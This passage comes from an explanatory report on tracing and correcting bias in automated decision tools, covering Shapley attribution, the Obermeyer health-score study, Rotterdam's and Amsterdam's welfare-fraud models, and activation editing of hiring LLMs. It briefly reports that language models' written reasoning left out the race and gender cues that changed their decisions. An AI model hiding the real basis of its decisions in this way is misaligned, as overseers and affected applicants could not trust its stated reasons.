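| Which choice in development put it there? | Retrain with one choice changed, or compare the target with what people really care about | Outside-the-box: training data, code and the definition of the target, plus independent outcomes |

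### One applicant's rejection

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its features. The best-known method uses Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the partners. The value for feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. *v*(*S*) is the tool's score when the features in *S* have the applicant's own values and all the others have typical values. The square bracket is the change in the score when feature *i* takes the applicant's value too. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when *i* switches from its typical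 value to the applicant's, taken over every possible order of switching the features.

Suppose an applicant from B differs from a typical applicant only in her employment gap and her past jobs:

| Features with the applicant's own values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 |
| Employment gap only | 0.58 |
| Past jobs only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.52 |

Switching the employment gap first lowers the score by 0.06, and switching it after past jobs lowers the score by 0.10. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.08, and the same calculation gives −0.04 for past jobs. Together they account for the whole 0.12 difference between her score and that of the typical applicant, who would have passed the cut-off of 0.60.

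With four features there are 16 combinations to score, and each added feature doubles the number, so software for large models usually estimates the values from a sample. The values also depend on which applicants are used for comparison. A typical applicant from B also has a long employment gap, so a comparison with that applicant attributes much less of the score to the gap than a comparison with all applicants does, and could hide the bias being investigated.

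Asking a language model for its reasons is not a reliable way to find the source of a bias, because the model's stated reasoning often leaves the bias out. A dishonest developer can also produce misleading attributions.

### The difference between the groups

The developer can measure how much employment gaps contribute to the 12-point difference by neutralising the feature, which means giving all 1,200 applicants the same employment gap, changing nothing else, and running the same version of the tool again. Suppose B's selection rate rises from 28% to 36% and A's stays at 40%, because as many people from A lose a place as gain one. The difference falls from 12 points to 4, so the feature accounts for 8 of the 12 points.

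Instead of giving everyone the same value, one can shuffle the values at random among the applicants. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, give a formula for this:

contribution of feature *j* = *G* − (1 ÷ *K*) × Σ *Gₖⱼ*

*G* is the original difference between the groups, *K* is the number of shuffles, and *Gₖⱼ* is the difference after the *k*th shuffle of feature *j*. The formula works for differences in selection rates, true positive rates or precision. A negative contribution means the feature was narrowing the difference.

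However, the 8 points depend on neutralising employment gaps first. Suppose the developer also tries past jobs, and A's rate stays at 40% throughout:

| Neutralised | Selection rate, group B | Difference from A |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 12 points |
| Employment gap | 36% | 4 points |
| Past jobs | 34% | 6 points |
| Both | 38% | 2 points |

Employment gaps account for 8 points if the developer neutralises them first, but only 4 if it neutralises past jobs first, because the two features overlap. Neutralising both adds 20 people from B to the 56 already selected. If nobody from B loses a place, 8 of those 20 were below the cut-off only because the two penalties were combined, and removing either one is enough to get them selected. All 8 are therefore counted under whichever feature the developer neutralises first.

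The Shapley formula can settle this by averaging over the orders, where *v* is now the difference between the groups. It assigns 6 points to employment gaps and 4 to past jobs, which leaves 2 for education and the skills test. The average is a convention for dividing up the difference, not a fact about the tool, so a developer who reports it should probably also give the range for employment gaps, which is 4 to 8.

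### When a proxy is also a useful predictor

Even if a feature produces the difference, it may be reasonable for the tool to use it. For example, payroll software may change so quickly that people who have been away for two years do the job less well at first. The employment gap would then be both a proxy for group B and a legitimate predictor of ability.

Unlike the effect on selection rates, the effect on qualified applicants can help separate the two. Neutralising the employment gap brings in 16 more people from B. If 14 of them are qualified, B's true positive rate rises from 50% to 64%, precision stays at about 89%, and the feature was mostly keeping out people who could do the job. If only 4 are qualified, the true positive rate rises to 54% and precision falls to 75%. In that case the feature was mostly screening out unqualified people, as the employer wanted, and dropping it means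 a larger share of those selected can't do the job.

Kusner and Loftus (2020, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*) point out that most data carries some bias, so a developer may have to choose between removing nearly everything and keeping biased data. Kusner and Loftus would instead model how the bias got into the data and estimate what the figures would have been without it.

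### The choice that put it there

Features are only the route by which a bias reaches the decision. To trace it back to a choice, the developer can retrain the tool with one thing changed. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the hiring tool, the developer added both new training data and the employment gap feature. Suppose it now trains the two missing combinations and gets these true positive rates for B:

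| | Old training data | Enlarged training data |
|---|---|---|
| Without employment gap | 60% (version 1.0) | 58% |
| With employment gap | 53% | 50% (version 1.1) |

B loses 7 or 8 points from the added feature and 2 or 3 from the new data, so the decision to add the feature caused most of the loss. Retraining the model without the feature differs from neutralising the feature in a finished tool, because a retrained model can give more weight to the remaining proxies.

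But all four versions learned from the managers' ratings, so the experiment can't show whether those ratings were unfair to B. Further study of the same data might not show it either. Kusner and Loftus point out that many causal models could have produced a given dataset, and that telling them apart takes experiments and expert knowledge. When a target is suspect, the most useful addition is a separate measure of what it was meant to capture.

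### A health score that predicted spending

The best-known case of tracing a bias to its source involved such a measure. Many American hospitals and insurers offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. The help is expensive, so they use software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used commercial tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

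The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the top-3% threshold, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above this threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

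The tool's inputs did not include race. The bias came from its target. It predicted how much a patient would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated this as a measure of need. Its cost predictions were fair by the usual test of calibration. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' attitudes. When less money is spent on one group's care, an accurate prediction of spending will understate how ill that group is.

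The researchers could find this because they had information that outsiders seldom have all together:

- The scores and the patients' later health, taken from diagnoses and laboratory tests, revealed that equal scores did not mean equal illness.
- The list of inputs ruled out direct use of race.
- The definition of the target, together with insurance records of cost, revealed why the scores went wrong.

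Someone with only the scores and the costs would have approved the tool. Feature attribution would probably not have helped much either, because it might have ranked past spending highly, which looks sensible in a model that predicts spending.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained three new models the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. None of the models used race. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3%.

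| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made that group somewhat less expensive, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

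Doctors, who could see more of each patient's records, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

The researchers had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished their analysis. The manufacturer then repeated it on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. With a new target that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. That result comes from a trial on stored data, using one measure of bias, and the improved tool had not yet reached hospitals when the study appeared. Still, changing only the target produced this fall, which is strong evidence that the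 target was the main cause of the bias.

A newer method, AEquity, may make a bad target easier to spot. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes the tool, which its developers tested on the same problem. They report that data on only 1,024 patients was enough to identify which of the three targets was least biased. But AEquity could only compare outcomes that somebody had already recorded. If the hiring employer has only managers' ratings, AEquity has nothing to compare them with.

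### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In Rotterdam, journalists had more of a model's internals but lacked the outcomes. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year the city typically investigated 1,000 or more of the highest-scoring recipients, sometimes by searching their homes.

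*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the model. The newsroom asked governments across Europe for the files behind similar systems, and only Rotterdam handed over a working model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead. Officials had unknowingly left the data in the charts' source code, according to The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023). The data contained no names, and the journalists kept it for their analysis.

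| Material | What it made visible |
|---|---|
| Source code | How the city built the model, and a test for bias that the city never used |
| Model file | The score of any real or invented person, and how it changes with one characteristic |
| Training data, without the fraud labels | Whom the model had learned from, and how scores differed between groups of real people |
| Internal evaluations | That the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than choosing people at random |

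Because the journalists had the model file, they could score two copies of the dataset, one with everybody marked as a man and the other with everybody marked as a woman. With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights regards selection by language as indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam later agreed that its language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some people born in the Netherlands also read and write poorly.

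Because the journalists had both the model and real people's data, they could separate a characteristic's own effect from the effects of features that accompany it. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the whole dataset. When the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the excess came from other features that parents tend to share. For gender, the other features worked in the opposite direction. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender from male to female raised the average score by almost 0.02. The overall difference alone would have made gender look about half as important to the model as it was.

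The training data also pointed to a possible cause. Age was the most important variable, and the model gave young people higher scores. But only 52 people in the dataset were under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. Some people were in the data because the city had picked them at random, others because of anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. A model trained on this mixture can learn how the city chose people to investigate instead of who commits fraud.

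The journalists couldn't tell whether it did so, because they never got the labels recording who had committed fraud. Without these, they couldn't compare error rates between men and women, or check whether the groups with higher scores committed more fraud. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some of their altered profiles described implausible people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. So they could explain what the model did with each characteristic in more detail than Obermeyer and colleagues needed to, but they couldn't establish which choice in development was at fault. Fraud labels for the randomly selected people would have helped them identify that choice more than further access to the model.

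Rotterdam accepted the overall findings. It said it had changed the variables four times and then suspended the model in 2021, because its own assessments had found bias it could not remove.

### Do explanations help people notice unfairness?

Researchers and developers can spend months on such an analysis. A recruiter looking at the hiring tool's output has perhaps a minute, and may see a chart with a red bar marking the employment gap. Developers often hope such charts will help people catch biased decisions.

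In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Navita Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a deliberately biased model. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the university instead, and the model marked down women's colleges. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each feature had contributed to the model's prediction. After the first ten applicants, the researchers disclosed that the model was biased, and told some of the people who saw universities which ones were linked to women.

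| Change | When gender was visible | When only the university was visible |
|---|---|---|
| Charts added | More people noticed unfairness, but they approved fewer women | No more people noticed, and they approved fewer women |
| Bias disclosed, no charts | No clear change | More people noticed if they also learned about the colleges, but their decisions were no fairer |
| Bias disclosed, with charts | They approved more women, but the ratio of women's to men's approvals did not clearly improve | More people noticed, and decisions became fairer |
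| Charts and disclosure, compared with neither | More people noticed, but decisions were no fairer | More people noticed, but decisions were no fairer |

The charts made decisions less fair even when they helped people see the problem. Disclosure undid some of that harm, but decisions were still no fairer than they were without charts. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others adopted the model's bias against women's colleges, saying that an applicant from one hadn't gone to a good college. In every condition, though, people made fairer decisions than the model would have made alone.

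The participants were not loan officers, and the researchers had assigned the genders so that women repaid less often in the data. Participants who agreed with the model could therefore score as more accurate, and the charts did raise measured accuracy. The result on proxies matters most for the hiring tool, which never sees an applicant's group. To recognize an employment gap as a proxy, a recruiter shown a red bar for it would already need to know that such gaps are more common in group B.

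People may also react to how an explanation looks, regardless of whether the advice is right. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) describes a study in which people guessed occupations from short biographies with a model's help. *When Should Humans Override AI?* (Gallaga), a university's summary of the study, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model when the words highlighted in the explanation concerned gender than when they concerned the job, but those overrides were no more accurate. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, people tended to accept errors that fitted gender stereotypes. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that such explanations do not reliably make outcomes fairer.

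The same three researchers and Luca Deck also published a critical survey in 2024 of 175 articles that linked explanations to fairness. They found that claims of a benefit were often vague, lacked a moral argument for why the benefit counted as fairness, or exaggerated what the methods could do.

In a recent experiment, Daish and colleagues asked 48 people to decide on parole for invented prisoners. Each person worked under three conditions, in varying order: alone, with simulated AI advice, and with simulated advice plus a simulated chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average difference between a participant's accuracy on Black and white prisoners was 27 points alone, 17 with advice and 11 with advice and charts. Most of the other fairness measures also improved significantly compared with working alone.

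But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with charts, and the researchers measured the size of each person's difference, ignoring its direction. Chance produces larger differences when there are fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60% of the time, whatever the prisoner's race, would show an average difference of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The reported figures are very close to these. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers of decisions, but judging by this arithmetic, they could account for most of the apparent gain. The precision of decisions to deny parole also rose, from 45% to 63%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

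Tools that display results for whole groups seem more promising for spotting a bias, though not for explaining it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for a system that recommends vacancies to job seekers, and tested it on 35 personnel staff and 35 job seekers. Of these 70 people, 42 correctly named the group that was worst off on an attribute they had chosen. Those who spent longer on the task did better, but understanding the fairness measures made no significant difference. After using the dashboard, the typical participant scored only 43% on a test of these measures. People already familiar with fairness measures felt they understood more, but did not clearly score higher.

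The dashboard also had a page labelled as causal analysis, but its diagram showed correlations between attributes such as gender and work experience. When Verheyden and colleagues asked participants which other attributes might have influenced the bias they had found, only ten used the page. Seven people named it as the most helpful part of the dashboard, although five of them had not used it for that task.

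## Correcting a bias and checking the result

The developer of the hiring tool has found that adding the employment gap caused most of group B's losses in version 1.1, and it has reason to doubt the managers' ratings. It could act on several parts of the system, but it doesn't control all of them.

| Where the remedy acts | Example for the hiring tool | Who can apply it | Information it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
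| Data and target | Add people the employers used to reject; replace the managers' ratings | Developer, often with outcomes from operators | Who is missing from the data, how people produced the labels, a separate measure of ability |
| Training | Drop the employment gap, or give some examples more weight | Developer | Training data with each person's group, results by group for every version tried |
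| Model internals | Neutralise what the model represents about race or gender | Whoever has the weights | Activations for texts with known cues to race or gender |
| Cut-off | Lower the score needed for an interview | Operator, if the developer allows it | Results by group at several cut-offs |
| Human review | Have recruiters read applications that narrowly failed | Operator | Scores, and the tool's known weaknesses |
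| Withdrawal | Return to an older version, or to recruiters alone | Operator for its own use; developer for every customer | The same measures for whatever replaces the tool |

An operator can move a cut-off without seeing the model's weights, but it can't change what the model learned to predict. An auditor can recommend a remedy or refuse to certify the tool, but if it designed the remedy itself, it would later have to check its own work.

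### Repairing the data or retraining

Researchers have proposed hundreds of methods for removing bias. Most of them maximise a model's accuracy while keeping some measure of fairness within a limit, such as a maximum gap in true positive rates. Weerts (2026) interviewed 14 data professionals in Dutch public and semi-public organisations for *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, and found that none of them used these methods.

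Weerts argues that such methods often fail because they ignore the cause of a gap. If the hiring tool has too little information about B, changing how it trains will help only a little. If the managers' ratings were unfair, nobody can tell from the data which workers deserved better ones, so equal error rates may still favour the wrong people. A method can also close a gap by treating the better-off group worse. The employer could equalise the true positive rates by raising the cut-off for A until A's rate fell to 50%, but this would turn away 100 more qualified people from A and help nobody in B.

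Weerts recommends repairing the cause instead. For the hiring tool, that might mean choosing a better target than managers' ratings and collecting data on the kinds of people the employers used to reject. Giving extra weight to existing examples can help if the data includes all kinds of people but in the wrong proportions. If some kinds are missing, developers usually need a new random sample. That is slow, because an employer may have to wait a year to learn how the new hires perform.

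In the meantime, the developer can compare the models it already has. Weerts notes that several models often predict about equally well overall but treat individuals differently. Going back to version 1.0 of the hiring tool would narrow the gap in true positive rates from 20 points to 6. Fewer qualified people from A would get through, but the same rule would apply to every applicant.

### Moving the cut-off

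If the employer keeps version 1.1 and lowers the cut-off for group B alone, from 0.60 to slightly under 0.50, the tool selects 26 more people from B, 20 of them qualified. Nothing changes for applicants from A.

| Measure | Group B before | Group B after | Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 28% | 41% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 6% | 12% | 10% |
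| Precision | 89.3% | 85.4% | 87.5% |

Qualified people now have the same chance of an interview in both groups, and the selection rates are almost equal. But the employer interviews six more unqualified people. B's false positive rate has doubled and is now higher than A's, and its precision has fallen below A's.

The employer could instead lower the cut-off to 0.50 for everyone. Based on the earlier figures, that would add 124 interviews instead of 26 and give true positive rates of 80% and 68%. Among people who scored between 0.50 and 0.60, 50 of the 100 from A were qualified, compared with 18 of the 24 from B. A score in this range therefore meant a 50% chance of being qualified for someone from A and a 75% chance for someone from B, so the tool was underrating B in this range.

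Human review offers a compromise. Recruiters could read all 124 applications without knowing anyone's group and invite the people they judge to be qualified. If they judged perfectly, they would invite 50 qualified people from A and 18 from B, and nobody unqualified from this range. The gap in true positive rates would still be 12 points, and real recruiters make mistakes. The doctors who reviewed the health scores described earlier corrected little of the bias.

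### Why a separate cut-off may be unlawful

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars employers from using different cut-off scores on employment-related tests, or adjusting the scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same section of the U.S. Code (1995) lets employers act on the results of professionally developed ability tests under certain conditions. The ban would probably cover a hiring tool's scores, and it has no exception for scores that underrate a group.

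Leaving the gap alone can be unlawful too. US federal guidelines in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations) have long treated a selection procedure that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. Under a common rule of thumb, the impact ratio should be at least four-fifths (0.80), and the hiring tool's is 0.70. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but the order did not repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. Weerts points out that the four-fifths rule has no legal standing in the Netherlands, where judges decide case by case.

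EU law generally forbids treating people differently because of a protected attribute, but it allows some "positive action" to make up for past disadvantage. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) reviews how strictly the EU's Court of Justice has limited this. In *Kalanke*, the Court rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman over an equally qualified man. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because an individual man's circumstances could still change the outcome. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a policy of hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

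A lower cut-off for B is applied automatically, and it would select someone from B who scored 0.52 while rejecting someone from A who scored 0.58. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares such cut-offs to quotas and warns that keeping them lawful may mean "walking a tightrope". *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) goes further and argues that the court has consistently rejected selection aimed at equal outcomes.

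Weerts and colleagues reply that these comparisons assume the uncorrected scores were neutral. If a score underrates one group, correcting it prevents discrimination and isn't preferential treatment. The makers of the dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The Institute answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

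The figures for scores between 0.50 and 0.60 would help the employer make that argument in Europe. But an opinion about a dating app is a weak basis for a hiring policy, and a separate cut-off also requires the employer to know each new applicant's group when deciding. Better data, different features or the same lower cut-off for everyone would probably be safer in both places.

### Editing a language model

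If a hiring tool runs on a language model, the easiest remedy for bias is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. They used paired résumés to measure the effect on interview rates.

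With simple prompts, the instructions kept the gaps close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. These details produced the gaps of up to 12 percentage points mentioned earlier, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta. Deleting the phrases about diversity from the description of Meta made little difference.

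Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the models had to be selective. Race and gender never appeared in the written reasoning, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed the cue.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations. As in the steering test described earlier, they found a direction for race and another for gender. Instead of pushing the model along these directions, they held it at the midpoint:

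*v*′ = *v* − Σ (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*) *u*

*v* is the original activations and *u* is a direction of length 1. ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is how far the activations lie along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The sum covers the race and gender directions. If *b* is 2 for the race direction and an application's activations lie at 5, the edit subtracts 3, so that the activations passed to later stages of the model indicate neither a Black nor a white applicant. The researchers made this edit at every layer and for every piece of text the model processed.

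In the four open models they edited, the gaps fell to below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only cue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had found the directions using simple artificial examples. It slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
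|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

A cruder edit that removed the directions completely left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The edit the researchers adopted changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8 points in settings that had shown no bias. This doesn't show that the edited models still picked the best candidates, because the same number of acceptances can go to different people. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, and the study covered only Black and white candidates and men and women.

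The edit neutralises a model's response to race and gender, so it might leave a penalty for employment gaps in place. Making the edit also requires access to the model's weights, so an employer that rents a closed model has to ask the supplier to do it.

Later tests of the finding about prompts had mixed results. Gao and colleagues also found that most newer models favoured Black names, but Vohra and Ravikiran found almost no difference. Both studies measured bias in unedited models, so neither tested the edit. Nguyen and Tan, whom Karvonen and Marks cite, had earlier edited the representation of race in two smaller models. Their edit cut bias by about half but worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. I would treat Karvonen and Marks's edit as promising for their four models, and test it on any other model before relying on it there.

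### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct a model's bias during training and tested the result, but the correction failed on new applicants. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed investigation, a decision caseworkers were making at the time. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a wrong flag can harm even someone who eventually gets the money.

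The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, such as assets and past benefits, and flagged scores above 0.56. It used no demographic features. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The city was unusually open about the model, though not equally open with everyone.

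| Who | What the city gave them | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Participation Council, up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates | The purpose, data, variables and bias analysis, from late 2021 | Advised the city to stop in March 2022; the city dropped variables such as age but went on |
| Data protection officials and the consultancy Deloitte | Consultation on the model | Approved it |
| City council | Notice of the pilot in the month it was due to start | Some members objected that they had no say |
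| Public | An entry in the national algorithm register | Anyone could read about the data and the human checks |
| Journalists | Code, documents, several versions of the model, and totals for real applicants | Published their own analysis in 2025 |

The journalists worked for Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how they sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for eight demographic divisions, before and after the correction. The arrangement required trust, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

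In 2022 the city tried the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
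| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. But among applicants who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, they were 1.7 times as likely. The city's measure understated the difference because such applicants made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group. People with a non-Western nationality fared worst, and were wrongly flagged at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one.

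The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that past investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. The developers could count each of the 60 as 0.83 of a person and each of the 40 as 1.25, which makes 50 in both groups. Among the people without the label, they would count each non-Western applicant as 1.25 and each Western applicant as 0.83. The model then learns from data in which the label is unrelated to nationality. Amsterdam adjusted the weights in these directions, but only for Western and non-Western nationality.

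The correction seemed to work on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in an internal test the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and so did the gap in how often a flag was wrong. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background.

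The live pilot ran for some months between April and September 2023 (accounts of the dates differ) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model also flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation.

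The city's own summary on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, describing the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis as inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance has better support, because they had the city's totals from the pilot and the summary gives no figures. The city may be right that the bias analysis was inconclusive. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

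Lighthouse Reports suggest that the cut-off was too low, because investigation-worthy cases were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but the cause of the reversal is less clear. The city also lost a way of finding out, because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with. (The Pulitzer Center's account differs here, and has a caseworker reviewing the same applications.)

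The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register lists the model as out of use, but after an update in September 2025 it still included the claim that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

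After stopping, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own earlier test had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias.

### A routine for retesting

Weerts observes in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview with Eindhoven University of Technology's magazine, that one can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. A correction therefore needs a test on people who applied after it took effect. If the hiring employer lowers the cut-off for everyone, its record of the retest might look like this:

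| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 1.1, cut-off of 0.50 for everyone since 1 March |
| Data | Everyone who applied from March to August, with interviews for a random sample of those rejected |
| Measures | Selection rate, impact ratio, true and false positive rates, and precision, with intervals |
| Groups | A and B, men and women, under and over 50, and men and women within B |
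| Comparison | Recruiters' own decisions on a random sample of the same applications |
| Next test | In six months, or after any update |
| Stop if | The measured true positive rate for any main group is more than 10 points below another's |

Fresh data matters because the employer chose the cut-off to suit last year's applicants. Even if the true positive rate among 100 qualified people from B were exactly 70%, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 78%. Circumstances also change. *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, from openresearch.amsterdam, describes another Amsterdam project in which analysts tested a model on the newest cases and found strong bias on almost every attribute. One feature counted how often citizens had reported an address. Older cases sometimes had no reports, but every new case had at least one because the city had changed how it opened cases.

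Testing every group on every measure helps catch corrections that narrow one gap but widen another, as happened to parents in Amsterdam. Comparing the tool with recruiters shows whether withdrawing it would help.

The stopping condition is the hardest entry to write. Amsterdam wanted certainty that its model did not discriminate, which no sample can provide. An employer could make the opposite mistake by withdrawing a tool only when the whole 95% interval for the gap between groups lies above 10 points. With 500 qualified applicants from A and 100 from B, the interval for the tool's original 20-point gap would run from about 9 to 31, so the tool would stay in use because the lower end is below 10.

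Acting on the measured gap works better. With the same numbers of applicants and a true positive rate of 70% in both groups, B's measured rate would fall more than 10 points below A's by chance in only about 2% of tests. A real gap of 20 points would trigger the rule about 97% of the time. These figures assume that the employer knows who was qualified, and they get worse if it has to estimate this from a sample of rejected applicants. For smaller groups, such as women within B, a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance, so the employer should collect more data before deciding whether to stop.

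## Checking that disclosures are complete and true

Applicants and regulators learn about a hiring tool mostly from what the employer and the developer publish, which may be incomplete or misleading. The employer may publish nothing, or publish a measure that misses the harm, such as precision without the true positive rate. Or its figures may not reflect its current use of the tool, for example because they come from an older version or another employer's applicants. A dishonest company can also give explanations and audit answers that make the system look fairer than it is, so outsiders need some evidence that the company did not select.

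New York City has required this kind of disclosure for longer than anywhere else. It was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, and it began enforcing its law on hiring tools in July 2023.

### What New York requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool. The developer may commission an audit for its customers, but the employer is responsible for ensuring that one is done.

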